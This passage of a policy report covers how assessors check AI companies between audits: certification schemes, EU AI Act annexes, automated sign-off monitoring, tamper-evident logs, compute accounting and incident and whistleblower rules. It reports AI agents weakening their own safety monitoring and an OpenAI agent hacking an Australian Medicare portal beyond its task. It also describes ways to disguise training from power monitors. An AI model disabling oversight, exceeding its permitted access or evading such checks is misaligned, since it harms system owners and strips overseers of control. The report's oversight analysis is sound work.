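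Other research has found that certification has benefits. Potoski and Prakash, in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), examined more than 3,000 American facilities and found that those with ISO 14001 certificates cut their pollution more than those without. Levine and Toffel, who also worked on the Californian inspection study, looked at ISO 9001, the quality management standard. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), they matched certified companies in California with similar uncertified ones. The certified companies were more likely to survive and grew faster, and their injury rates fell slightly.

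These findings are compatible, because certified organisations can do better on average even if some of them treat the standard as paperwork. It is harder to tell how much of the difference the certificate caused, since well-run companies may be more likely to apply, and matching companies on size and industry only partly corrects for that. The variation among certified companies matters more to a customer or regulator, because certified companies are more likely to follow their own rules, but the certificate doesn't identify the ones that don't.

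ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for much research of this kind. The gap could be wider than in environmental management, where an outsider can at least measure emissions.

### Notified bodies and self-assessment in the EU

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system that covers how they design, develop and test those AI systems. Depending on the AI system, either the developer or a notified body checks the quality management system. A notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before they go on the market.

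Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines a company's quality management system and the technical documentation of each AI system. It can have full access to the training and testing data where its work requires this. If the company's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. If every other reasonable way of checking has failed, it can also gain access to the trained model and its parameters.

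After approving the quality management system, the body audits the company periodically to make sure it still applies the system. The company must let the body into the premises where staff design, develop and test the AI systems. The company must also tell the body about any intended change to the quality management system, and the body decides whether a new assessment is necessary.

Assessment under Annex VII goes further than ISO certification because the same assessor examines both the organisation and the product. An auditor who found a release without a sign-off could test the released system to see whether anything had gone wrong. But Annex VII sets no interval for the audits, so a body could comply by visiting every three months or every three years.

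Under *Annex VI*, the company carries out the whole assessment itself. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that its development process and post-launch monitoring are consistent with that documentation. A market surveillance authority can check the company later, but the product is already on sale by then.

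Most high-risk uses on the Act's main list, including hiring, fall under Annex VI, so the example company could sell its software in the EU based on its own assessment. Annex VII is mainly for biometric systems, such as facial recognition. According to VDE, a German standards and testing organisation, it applies to them when the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications (technical documents that explain how to comply) are not available.

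AI in regulated products such as medical devices goes through the assessment procedure for that product. The Digital Omnibus amended Article 43 so that this assessment must also cover the quality management system, and Annex VII's rules on periodic audits and access to premises apply (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Makers of medical AI will therefore face closer scrutiny of how they run their organisations than makers of hiring software.

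These requirements do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for uses on the main list and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, mainly because the harmonised standards were late, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The example company therefore has a reason to launch its next version before December 2027.

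The two annexes also leave out general-purpose models. A frontier developer will not need a notified body's approval for how it decides to release a new model, unless it builds the model into a high-risk system that requires such approval.

### Adding technical tests

A newer scheme is meant to combine certification with testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering by a company called AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' association. It pairs certification to AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents, with a SOC 2 examination, an established audit of a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. Testers try out the agents directly and repeat the tests every quarter.

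Over three years, that would mean about twelve rounds of tests, compared with one full audit and two shorter ones under ISO/IEC 42001. Quarterly tests are much more likely to catch an agent that has become less safe since the last update. But like other tests of a product, they don't show whether a safety reviewer approved the updates. The SOC 2 examination could cover that if the company includes its release procedure among the controls to be examined.

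Desai considers the scheme a promising step but warns that better methods can't guarantee credible results without competent and independent assessors. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and so has an interest in high barriers to entry. Still, it is hard to dispute the article's warning that customers may mistake a limited result for approval of the whole system if the major risks fall outside an assessment's scope.

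| Scheme | Who assesses | What they examine | Follow-up | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An outside certifier | Management system within a stated scope | On-site audit at least yearly; full audit in the third year | Voluntary |
| AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | Outside auditors and testers | A company's controls and its AI agents | Technical tests every quarter | Voluntary |
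| EU Annex VII | A notified body | Quality management system, documentation and, where needed, data and models | Periodic audits with no set interval | Applies from December 2027 |
| EU Annex VI | The company itself | Its own quality management system and documentation | The company's own monitoring | Applies from December 2027 |

### Should a national AI safety body issue certificates?

ISO/IEC 17021-1 expressly allows government bodies to certify companies and applies the same requirements to them as to private certifiers.

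A state certificate would carry more authority. Customers who have never heard of a particular audit firm would recognise the government's name. A public certifier would not depend on the companies it certifies for its income, and a legislature could give it powers that no private auditor has. If a company refuses to show a private certifier its deployment logs, the certifier can only withhold or withdraw the certificate, whereas an official with powers like those of the EU's AI Office could copy the logs without the company's consent.

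The work would need a lot of staff, however. Suppose a national body certified 500 companies the same size as the one in the example. The first audits would take 4,250 auditor days, or a year's work for about 21 people at 200 days each. That is more than half the size of the AI Office's evaluation unit. Surveillance would then occupy about seven people a year. Most of the 500 companies would probably sell fairly harmless software, and the experts auditing them would have less time for the few developers whose models could do serious damage.

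Another obstacle is that a certifier may not act as a consultant on management systems, and this rule extends to the part of government that issues the certificates. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, supports companies' decisions about safety. Some of that help is technical and might not count as consultancy, but outsiders would reasonably doubt a certificate from a body that had helped to design what it was certifying. The government would have to separate advising from certifying, and the two would compete for the same few experts.

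Liability is also awkward when the certifier is a government. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to have insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to their customers' turnover. It should cover injury, damage and financial loss caused by failures in how a certified company manages AI. A government can pay such claims out of taxes, or pass a law that protects it from them, but either would be unpopular after an accident at a company it had certified.

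A government that certifies companies may find it hardest to withdraw a certificate that turns out to be wrong. A private certifier that does this loses a customer and suffers some embarrassment, but a government has to admit that its own officials made a mistake, perhaps about a company that employs thousands of people and supplies its ministries. Officials may therefore be tempted to ask for another corrective plan instead. A certifier is also supposed to refuse a customer if their relationship threatens its impartiality too much, which could prevent governments from certifying many of the AI companies they buy from or invest in.

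The EU has chosen a compromise for some of the systems that the AI Office supervises. When such a system needs an outside assessment before it goes on sale, the Office is responsible for the assessment, but the Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, which the company pays directly. If a body does the work badly, the Commission can withdraw the delegation with immediate effect under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Commission thus keeps its authority over the result without having to employ all the auditors. It may also be quicker to correct a bad assessment because it can blame the notified body.

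For most national bodies, an arm's-length role like this looks better than issuing certificates. They could help write the criteria, leave routine audits to private certifiers, and have their own staff repeat a few of those audits each year, at short notice and at companies they choose themselves. If officials found three releases without forms at a company that had just passed, they would know the company had a problem and its certifier probably did too.

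## Automated monitoring between audits

If staff at the company that sells hiring software stop getting safety sign-offs the week after a certification audit, the certificate stays valid and customers probably won't find out until the auditors return, perhaps a year later. An on-site assessor or a regulator that requires incident reports might notice sooner. Software can check every release on the day it happens.

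### From a record to a finding

Automated monitoring only works for controls that leave a record each time they operate. The sign-off rule suits it well because the reviewer creates a record when approving a model, and the deployment system creates another when putting the model into service.

The software automatically collects the deployment and approval records and compares them. For every deployment, it looks for an earlier time-stamped approval that covers the same version of the model and the same use, and comes from someone entitled to give it. Without the time check, a form filled in a week after deployment would pass. The software can match versions by comparing cryptographic fingerprints.

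Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, suggest almost the same rule for high-risk uses, requiring an approval on record before any deployment is complete. Their open-source prototype records people's decisions in the same log as technical events such as training runs. Staff can also record a waiver, with an owner, a reason and limits on its scope. A monitor can then tell an authorised exception from a lapse, and an assessor can see whether exceptions have become routine.

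*Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) points out that records do not count for or against a claim until something else selects the claim to test, checks whether the evidence is recent enough and applies a threshold. For the sign-off rule, somebody has to decide in advance how old an approval may be and whether a small change to a filter needs a new one.

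When a deployment fails the comparison, the software raises an alert and a person investigates. At the example company, it would have raised three alerts for the year's fifteen releases. Suppose the investigator finds that the first release was approved under the model's old name, the second was an emergency return to a version the reviewer had approved a month before, and the third used a model nobody had reviewed.

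The assessor then has to reconsider the last audit, which found that the sign-off rule was working. If the unreviewed release was an oversight that the company has corrected, the assessor might confirm the finding and note the exception. If a manager told engineers to skip the review, the assessor should withdraw the finding.

The company could also set its deployment system to block any model without a matching approval. This is better than an alert because it stops the release. But somebody will still be able to override the block in an emergency, so the monitor should report every override and any change to who is allowed to make one.

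### What companies can already monitor

Many companies already collect some audit evidence automatically. Their staff used to screenshot settings and assemble policy documents by hand, which typically took more than 100 hours per audit, according to *AI Trust OS* (2026). Products such as Vanta, Drata and Secureframe now connect to a company's cloud, code and identity systems, fetch the settings on a schedule and match them to the requirements of a standard.

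Automated monitoring works well for access rights. A daily check can compare the people who can copy a model's weights with the people whose jobs require it, and flag, for example, a contractor who left in March but still has a working account. The main weakness is that monitoring covers only the systems the company has connected to it.

The US government has gone further with FedRAMP, its programme for assessing cloud services for use by federal agencies. FedRAMP used to rely on long, static documents. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025) describes a pilot that replaced them with security indicators and automated, machine-readable evidence. For each indicator, FedRAMP asks the provider to state what it checks, which automated and human processes it uses, and how often they run.

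Some of the indicators relate closely to the sign-off problem. Under FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), providers must keep reviewing whether their change procedures work and keep testing changes throughout deployment. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* requires assessors to examine the effectiveness, completeness and integrity of the provider's own automated checks, so they spend their time on how the evidence was produced.

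In its review of the pilot's second phase, FedRAMP reported that providers could build automated checks into their existing tools, and that reviews went faster when providers had clearly defined what counted as a failure. FedRAMP was judging its own scheme, which concerns cloud security. The review shows that this kind of monitoring is practical, but not that it reduces breaches.

AI companies also need to monitor which models and filters are in service. A company can easily compare a deployed file's fingerprint with that of the approved file, but it is harder to prove that a given answer came from the approved model. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks this for some of its live systems. It also attaches digital signatures to all internal traffic in tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, and has already found one rare, harmless fault this way.

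By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. These records would be very useful to an outside assessor, but the published goal covers only Anthropic's own monitoring.

*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes a prototype that runs seven automatic probes while a developer trains a model. They record fingerprints of the data and the finished weights, along with details of the software and hardware, and link each record to an article of the EU AI Act.

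| What to monitor | Example of an alert | State of the technology in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | A model went into service without an earlier approval | Simple to build from existing records; open-source prototype for AI |
| Access rights | A former contractor can still copy model weights | In routine use |
| Deployed models and filters | Somebody loosened a filter without a review | Routine for comparing files; prototype for proving which model gave an answer |
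| Changes to the logs | An old entry no longer matches its code | Established elsewhere; prototypes for AI governance |
| Computing power | The chips did much more work than the company declared | Mostly research |

### Logs that reveal tampering

Programmers mainly use logs to find faults. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that ordinary logs are therefore not guaranteed to be complete or unaltered. An assessor who relies on a deployment log needs both guarantees.

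One way to expose alterations is to link the entries in a chain. The software gives each entry a short code, calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. If somebody changes the date of an approval from Thursday to Tuesday, the entry no longer matches its code. If they also recalculate that code, the next entry's code no longer matches. A program can recalculate the whole chain and report the first mismatch, as Ojewale and colleagues' prototype does.

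A company that controls the entire log can still defeat a simple chain by changing an entry and recalculating every later code, or by deleting the most recent entries. To prevent this, the company can send the latest code to its assessor every night. The assessor can later check that the log still contains each of those codes in the right order. Each code is only 64 characters long and reveals practically nothing about the log's contents.

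The technique is well established. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) cites Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. But a linked log protects only what somebody put into it. If a reviewer signs without reading the test results, the approval is worthless even though the log preserves it accurately.

### Accounting for computing power

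A deployment log also won't reveal a model a company has trained in secret. Compute accounting could, because training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power. An assessor adds up the computing for the uses the company has declared and compares the total with how much computing its chips did or could have done. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the declared uses would ideally account for 100% of the computing.

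Suppose a data centre can do 100 units of work a month and the company can account for 95. If the smallest training run that worries the assessor needs 10 units, the company can't have hidden such a run within a single month, but it could have hidden one by spreading it over two.

An assessor would also need to rerun a sample of the declared uses to check that they are true. Even an honest declaration may not match the number of operations the chips performed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A company might declare a training run of 10^25 operations when its chips did 1.5 × 10^25, and the difference would look like hidden work.

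*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that issues receipts for all the work its chips do, so that a developer could prove it had not trained a model above a certain size. The receipts would be only as reliable as the chip's resistance to tampering by its owner, and tamper-resistant monitoring on chips does not exist yet. Brundage and colleagues think compute accounting is hard to do well and expect auditors to take companies' figures on trust at the lower assurance levels.

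A sensor outside the company's control would avoid some of these problems. During training, chips usually alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and communicating with each other, so a data centre's power use rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding this pattern with an external power meter. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and wrongly flagged 1% of other workloads.

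Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but a day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93–267% more computing to get the same result. The results are encouraging, but the researchers simulated the data centre's power use, and other work with a similar rhythm can set off the detector.

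Measuring how much computing took place is harder than detecting training. The same team concluded in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that power readings alone set only a weak limit on hidden computing, although rerunning declared work can tighten that limit a lot. An assessor of organisational governance could use a power meter to show that a company was training a model it hadn't declared, but would then have to find out who knew.

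### Matching checks to the speed of change

Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. Checking everything continuously would be wasteful, since a company's board changes much less often than its filters. Slow-moving matters such as safety culture, governance and release procedures would get a deep audit once or twice a year. A new release, a training run or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor settings, model behaviour and patterns of use.

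An auditor could review the wording of the sign-off rule and the reviewer's independence once a year, and examine a decision to launch a major model soon after it is made. Software could match approvals to deployments every day.

Gomez and colleagues similarly recommend that companies' own auditors complement periodic audits with automated checks, mainly for technical systems, because these checks demand less of staff. Internal auditors in other industries typically look at high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Even in risky industries they rarely repeat an audit every quarter, because each one can take weeks and distracts the staff they examine. Some organisations use rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks, to look into an unexpected problem.

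More frequent checks help little if an audit's old conclusion stays in force. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit finding to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings. If one of those conditions stopped holding, the finding would lapse or drop to a lower level until someone reviewed it.

For example, an auditor might conclude that the sign-off rule works as long as all releases go through one deployment system and only two named people can override it. If the company gave a third person override rights, the monitor would flag the auditor's finding the same day. Under an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, by contrast, the certifier depends on the company to report major changes.

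Similarly, an aviation company may need to amend its certificate when its organisation or activities change. AI companies change their products far more often, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger a new assessment. If every small update suspends a finding, readers will learn to ignore suspensions. A strict trigger could also tempt a company to delay a security fix to keep its certificate.

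### How much sooner a monitor finds a breach

Monitoring can find breaches that would otherwise continue until the next yearly audit. Suppose that breaches start at random times and continue until found, and that each audit finds every ongoing breach. With yearly audits alone, breaches would last six months on average, ranging from a few days for one that starts just before an audit to nearly twelve months for one that starts just after.

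Now suppose software instantly detects 60% of breaches and the yearly audit finds the rest. The average delay is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 6, or 2.4 months. Without monitoring, the company would need an audit about every five months to do as well.

The average combines two very different groups, because breaches that the software can't detect still last six months on average. These breaches may also be more serious. For example, software can easily detect a missing approval, but it would struggle to detect that a reviewer was pressured to approve.

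The result also assumes that somebody deals with each alert immediately. If investigators take a month to get to each one, the average delay rises to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3 months, the same as auditing twice a year with no monitoring.

Monitoring is more valuable because audits miss some breaches. If each yearly audit has only a 50% chance of finding a continuing breach, the breach goes undetected for an average of 18 months without monitoring. Monitoring that instantly detected 60% of breaches would cut that average to 7.2 months.

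### Why most alerts can be false

Matching approvals to deployments should produce few false alarms because the rule is exact and there are few releases. False alarms are harder to avoid when monitoring requires judgement, as with software that reads AI agents' activity for signs of misconduct, because innocent actions far outnumber breaches.

Suppose staff and AI agents take 10,000 actions a day, one of which is a breach. A monitor catches 95% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the other actions. On an average day it raises 0.95 correct alerts and 99.99 false ones, so only about one alert in 106 is real. At ten minutes each, the alerts would take nearly 17 hours a day to investigate, or the full-time work of about two people.

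Catching more breaches would hardly change this. Even if the monitor caught every breach, fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. Reducing the rate of false alarms helps much more:

| Innocent actions wrongly flagged | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | About 1 | 49% |

A company can reduce false alarms by making its rules more precise or by running a second, independent check on every alert. A monitor that flags fewer actions will usually miss more real breaches too, so the company should also have people review a random sample of unflagged actions. Without this review, nobody will know whether the monitor catches 95% of breaches now or did so before the change.

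Investigators who see more than 100 false alerts for each real one may start closing alerts without reading them. The company's log would then record every alert as handled, including those nobody had read.

### Conduct without records, and numbers that become targets

Monitoring software will not record a manager telling the safety reviewer in a corridor that the launch will go ahead whatever happens. It may pick up indirect signs of this pressure, such as test results that reach the reviewer an hour before the deadline. But Ojewale and colleagues caution that an audit trail shows the order of events, not their causes. An assessor would still have to interview the reviewer, and could use the monitoring data to choose which releases to ask about.

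Staff may also learn to score well on a monitored measure without following the purpose of the rule. If a company reports the share of its releases that had approval, a reviewer can raise it to 100% by approving every release within a minute. Engineers can do the same by calling a new release a "configuration change" that needs no approval. An assessor can make this harder by tracking several measures together, including how long reviews take and how often reviewers refuse. The assessor can also occasionally change some of the measures without telling the company in advance.

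### Who controls the data

The company usually runs the systems that produce the records, so it can leave a system out of the monitoring or change what that system reports. An assessor can test for this by following a few releases from the engineer's computer to the product and checking that the monitor recorded each step. With the company's agreement, the assessor could also stage a harmless breach without warning the staff who handle alerts, and see whether anyone responds.

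AI agents, as well as employees, can interfere with monitoring. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reported that agents at the company had weakened its safety monitoring in the course of their work. A sensible precaution is to run the monitor under accounts that neither the agents nor the engineers they work for can change. The monitor should also raise an alert when a data source stops sending records, since it might otherwise report no breaches.

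A national AI safety body might want a live feed from every developer so that it didn't have to rely on the companies' own reports, but the feed would attract spies and thieves because it could show who has access to model weights and which safeguards have just changed. It is safer to run the checks inside the company and send out only the results, such as "15 deployments, 12 matched, 3 alerts", with the nightly code from the log. Officials would get less information, and would need the right to visit and examine the underlying records when a result looked odd.

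### Cost and false confidence

Continuous auditing needs expensive software and specialists to maintain it, and Gomez and colleagues consider it the least mature of the options they compared. A smaller company could begin with controls that already produce good records, such as access rights and deployments, and leave compute accounting to the few developers whose training runs are large enough to warrant it.

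A company can also save money by dropping checks that add nothing, but it is hard to tell which those are. Anthropic used to check a sample of its training data and rewards against its constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It stopped the routine checks because they found nothing that other reviews had missed, and a recent rerun again found nothing. The check may well have been redundant, but it would also have found nothing if it couldn't detect problems. Planting a few known errors in the sample would help to show whether it could.

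The same doubt applies to any monitor that reports no breaches. The monitoring software needs checking, and so does whatever checks it. Gomez and colleagues mention that this could become an infinite regress. In practice, a person has to test the monitor from time to time, as FedRAMP requires its assessors to do.

Software developers seem to see the risk of trusting such tools too far. Those surveyed for *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) wanted AI to collect compliance evidence and mark the gaps in it, but not to declare a service compliant. An assessor could likewise ask that a company's monitoring reports present evidence and gaps without declaring the company compliant. If the software can check only 12 of a company's 20 governance controls, the report should list the other eight and when a person last examined each.

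## Incident reports and staff disclosures

Between audits, an assessor relies on people as well as software to learn that something has gone wrong. Some of this information comes from incident reports that companies must file, and some from employees who decide to tell an outsider what they have seen. Either can give the assessor a reason to return early.

### What developers must report

The main reporting duties for frontier developers come from California, New York and the EU. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

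The definition is narrow. It covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, including theft and tampering, if it leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model, if it leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as an autonomous cyberattack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

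New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), this period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger is useful because a company in California could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until its investigation ended.

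The EU Code of Practice counts more kinds of harm. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch responsible-AI organisation, these include serious harm to one person's health, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The longest deadline is 15 days. The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The report must include the chain of events and the root cause, whereas California requires only the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

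| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in urgent cases | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority in urgent cases | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
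| EU Code of Practice | Also serious harm to one person, to rights, to property or to the environment | 2 to 15 days from becoming aware | AI Office | Voluntary way to meet legal duties that took effect in August 2025; enforcement began in August 2026 |

New York is still preparing to implement the RAISE Act. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and in November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million in either state, and New York can seek up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

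California and New York exempt the reports from their public records laws, so an outside assessor should ask the company for copies of whatever it filed. California will publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027, and New York will do the same from January 2028.

Under these rules, a skipped safety sign-off counts as an incident only if harm follows. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own published framework but doesn't require the developer to report the breach, so news of the lapse would probably have to come from staff.

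### The Medicare portal breach

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, but officials did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without a public model's usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

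OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. It had found no evidence that the model accessed personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that nobody believed it had done so "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI documented the breach, and at least 29 more before it told Services Australia by email. A reporting deadline would have affected only the second delay, because such deadlines start when the company learns of the incident. If SB 53 had covered the breach and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, the report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before the email. Under New York's 72-hour rule, it would have been due on 15 August.

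The breach probably fell outside both definitions, since it injured nobody and the agent does not seem to have deceived OpenAI. The EU Code might count it as a serious cybersecurity breach, but lawyers dispute whether EU duties cover incidents during testing. Under all these rules, the report goes to a regulator rather than to the victim. California may pass reports to the US federal government, but SB 53 does not mention foreign governments, so even a report filed on time might never have reached the Australian government.

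The Australian government also caused a delay. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia saw it. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email was sent. A national AI safety body could avoid such delays by giving developers a contact who is on duty day and night.

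Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Albanese told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. That criticism seems fair for the month after 12 August, when OpenAI knew about the breach and Services Australia did not. In OpenAI's favour, it searched its old records and disclosed what it found, and Services Australia had apparently not noticed the intrusion. But the government, relying on self-reports, did not know about a breach of its own system for 83 days, even though OpenAI had records of the run from the start.

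### What the number of reports can show

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). A rival that has published none may have better-behaved agents or may not have reviewed its logs.

The number of incident reports a company files depends on how many incidents it has, how many it detects and how many of those it discloses. Suppose one company has 20 incidents a year, detects 90% of them and reports all of those, so it files 18 reports. A second company has 60 incidents, detects 20% and reports half of those, so it files six. Judged by reports alone, the second company looks three times safer, even though it has three times as many incidents. A regulator that punished companies for the number of reports they filed would encourage them to detect and disclose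 fewer incidents.

A lack of incident reports is weak evidence that a company has had no incidents if it detects few of them. A company that has ten incidents a year and a 5% chance of detecting each will detect none in about 60% of years (0.95 to the tenth power). Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that a company has ten incidents a year or none. After a year without reports, the assessor should still put the chance of ten at about 37%. If the company detected half its incidents and reported all those it detected, a year without reports would be much more reassuring, because a company with ten incidents a year would have such a year only about once in a thousand years. An assessor therefore has to test a company's ability to detect incidents and its willingness to report them before treating a lack of reports as reassuring.

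### Protected channels for staff

Employees can disclose things that a company is unlikely to report about itself, such as a manager telling a safety reviewer to approve a launch. Employees who do this risk losing their jobs, so several laws protect them from retaliation.

The EU's AI Office runs an online reporting tool. People with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the office supervises, can use it to send documents anonymously in any EU language, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. A secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. Follow-up questions help an assessor because someone may first write only that "reviews are a formality", without specifying which reviews.

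The Commission launched its AI Act whistleblower tool before the EU's whistleblower directive automatically protected people who reported breaches of the Act. Until that protection began on 2 August 2026, confidentiality was the main safeguard, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains. The AI Office should tell whistleblowers within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what it has done about their reports.

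SB 53 has more detailed rules for AI companies in California. It protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law's AI rules. They can report their concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. If an employee shows that a disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

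Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for staff concerns. They must give monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and share concerns and responses with officers and directors every quarter. An assessor can ask to see the quarterly reports and check whether the directors acted on them.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* welcomes the law but finds large gaps. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law is protected only if the danger could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, which is hard to judge in advance. Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection, although AI companies often use them for safety work. California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which would not deter a company with $500 million in revenue, though an employee can also sue for damages.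 New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and dangers to a single person.

California protects reports of ordinary breaches of the law more broadly. Any employee can report them to a government agency, and a large developer breaks the law if it ignores its own framework. If that framework requires a sign-off before release, an engineer at the company could therefore safely tell the attorney general that a model was released without one. Telling a private assessor would be riskier, because SB 53's list of protected recipients doesn't include organisations such as METR or Apollo Research.

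### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 made that risk more concrete. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

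The researchers dispute this. Korbak reported being told that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had been careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

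Outsiders can't settle this from the public statements. A researcher could break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company could enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. To judge between the accounts, an assessor would need to see the policy, the messages to METR and what OpenAI did about similar breaches by other staff.

The researchers wrote that they feared that communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. Even if OpenAI was right, employees who know that a colleague lost a job over contact with METR, but don't know what the colleague did wrong, have good reason to say as little as possible.

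Companies have secrets to protect, and an employee who sends an assessor details of an unpatched flaw could cause real harm. A sensible precaution is for the company to tell staff in writing, before an assessment starts, what they may share with the assessor and through which channel. The assessment agreement could also require the company to inform its board before it disciplines anyone for something they told the assessor. If the company refuses these terms, the assessor should say so in the report and give less weight to reassuring answers in interviews.

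### Checking the reports

To check whether a company reports everything it should, an assessor can start with the traces that incidents leave in other systems, such as emergency calls to engineers, models suddenly taken offline, cancelled passwords and outside complaints. For each trace, the company should have either a report or a written reason for not filing one. The assessor should examine these reasons closely, because staff can avoid a report by classifying an incident as minor.

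The assessor can then use the logs and messages to build a timeline of each serious incident: when it happened, when software first flagged it, when a person first read the alert, when somebody decided it was reportable, and when the company told the authorities. In the Medicare case, this would separate the weeks when OpenAI had not found the breach from the weeks when it knew but had not told Australia. The company needs better monitoring to shorten the first delay, and the assessor should question the decision-makers about the second.

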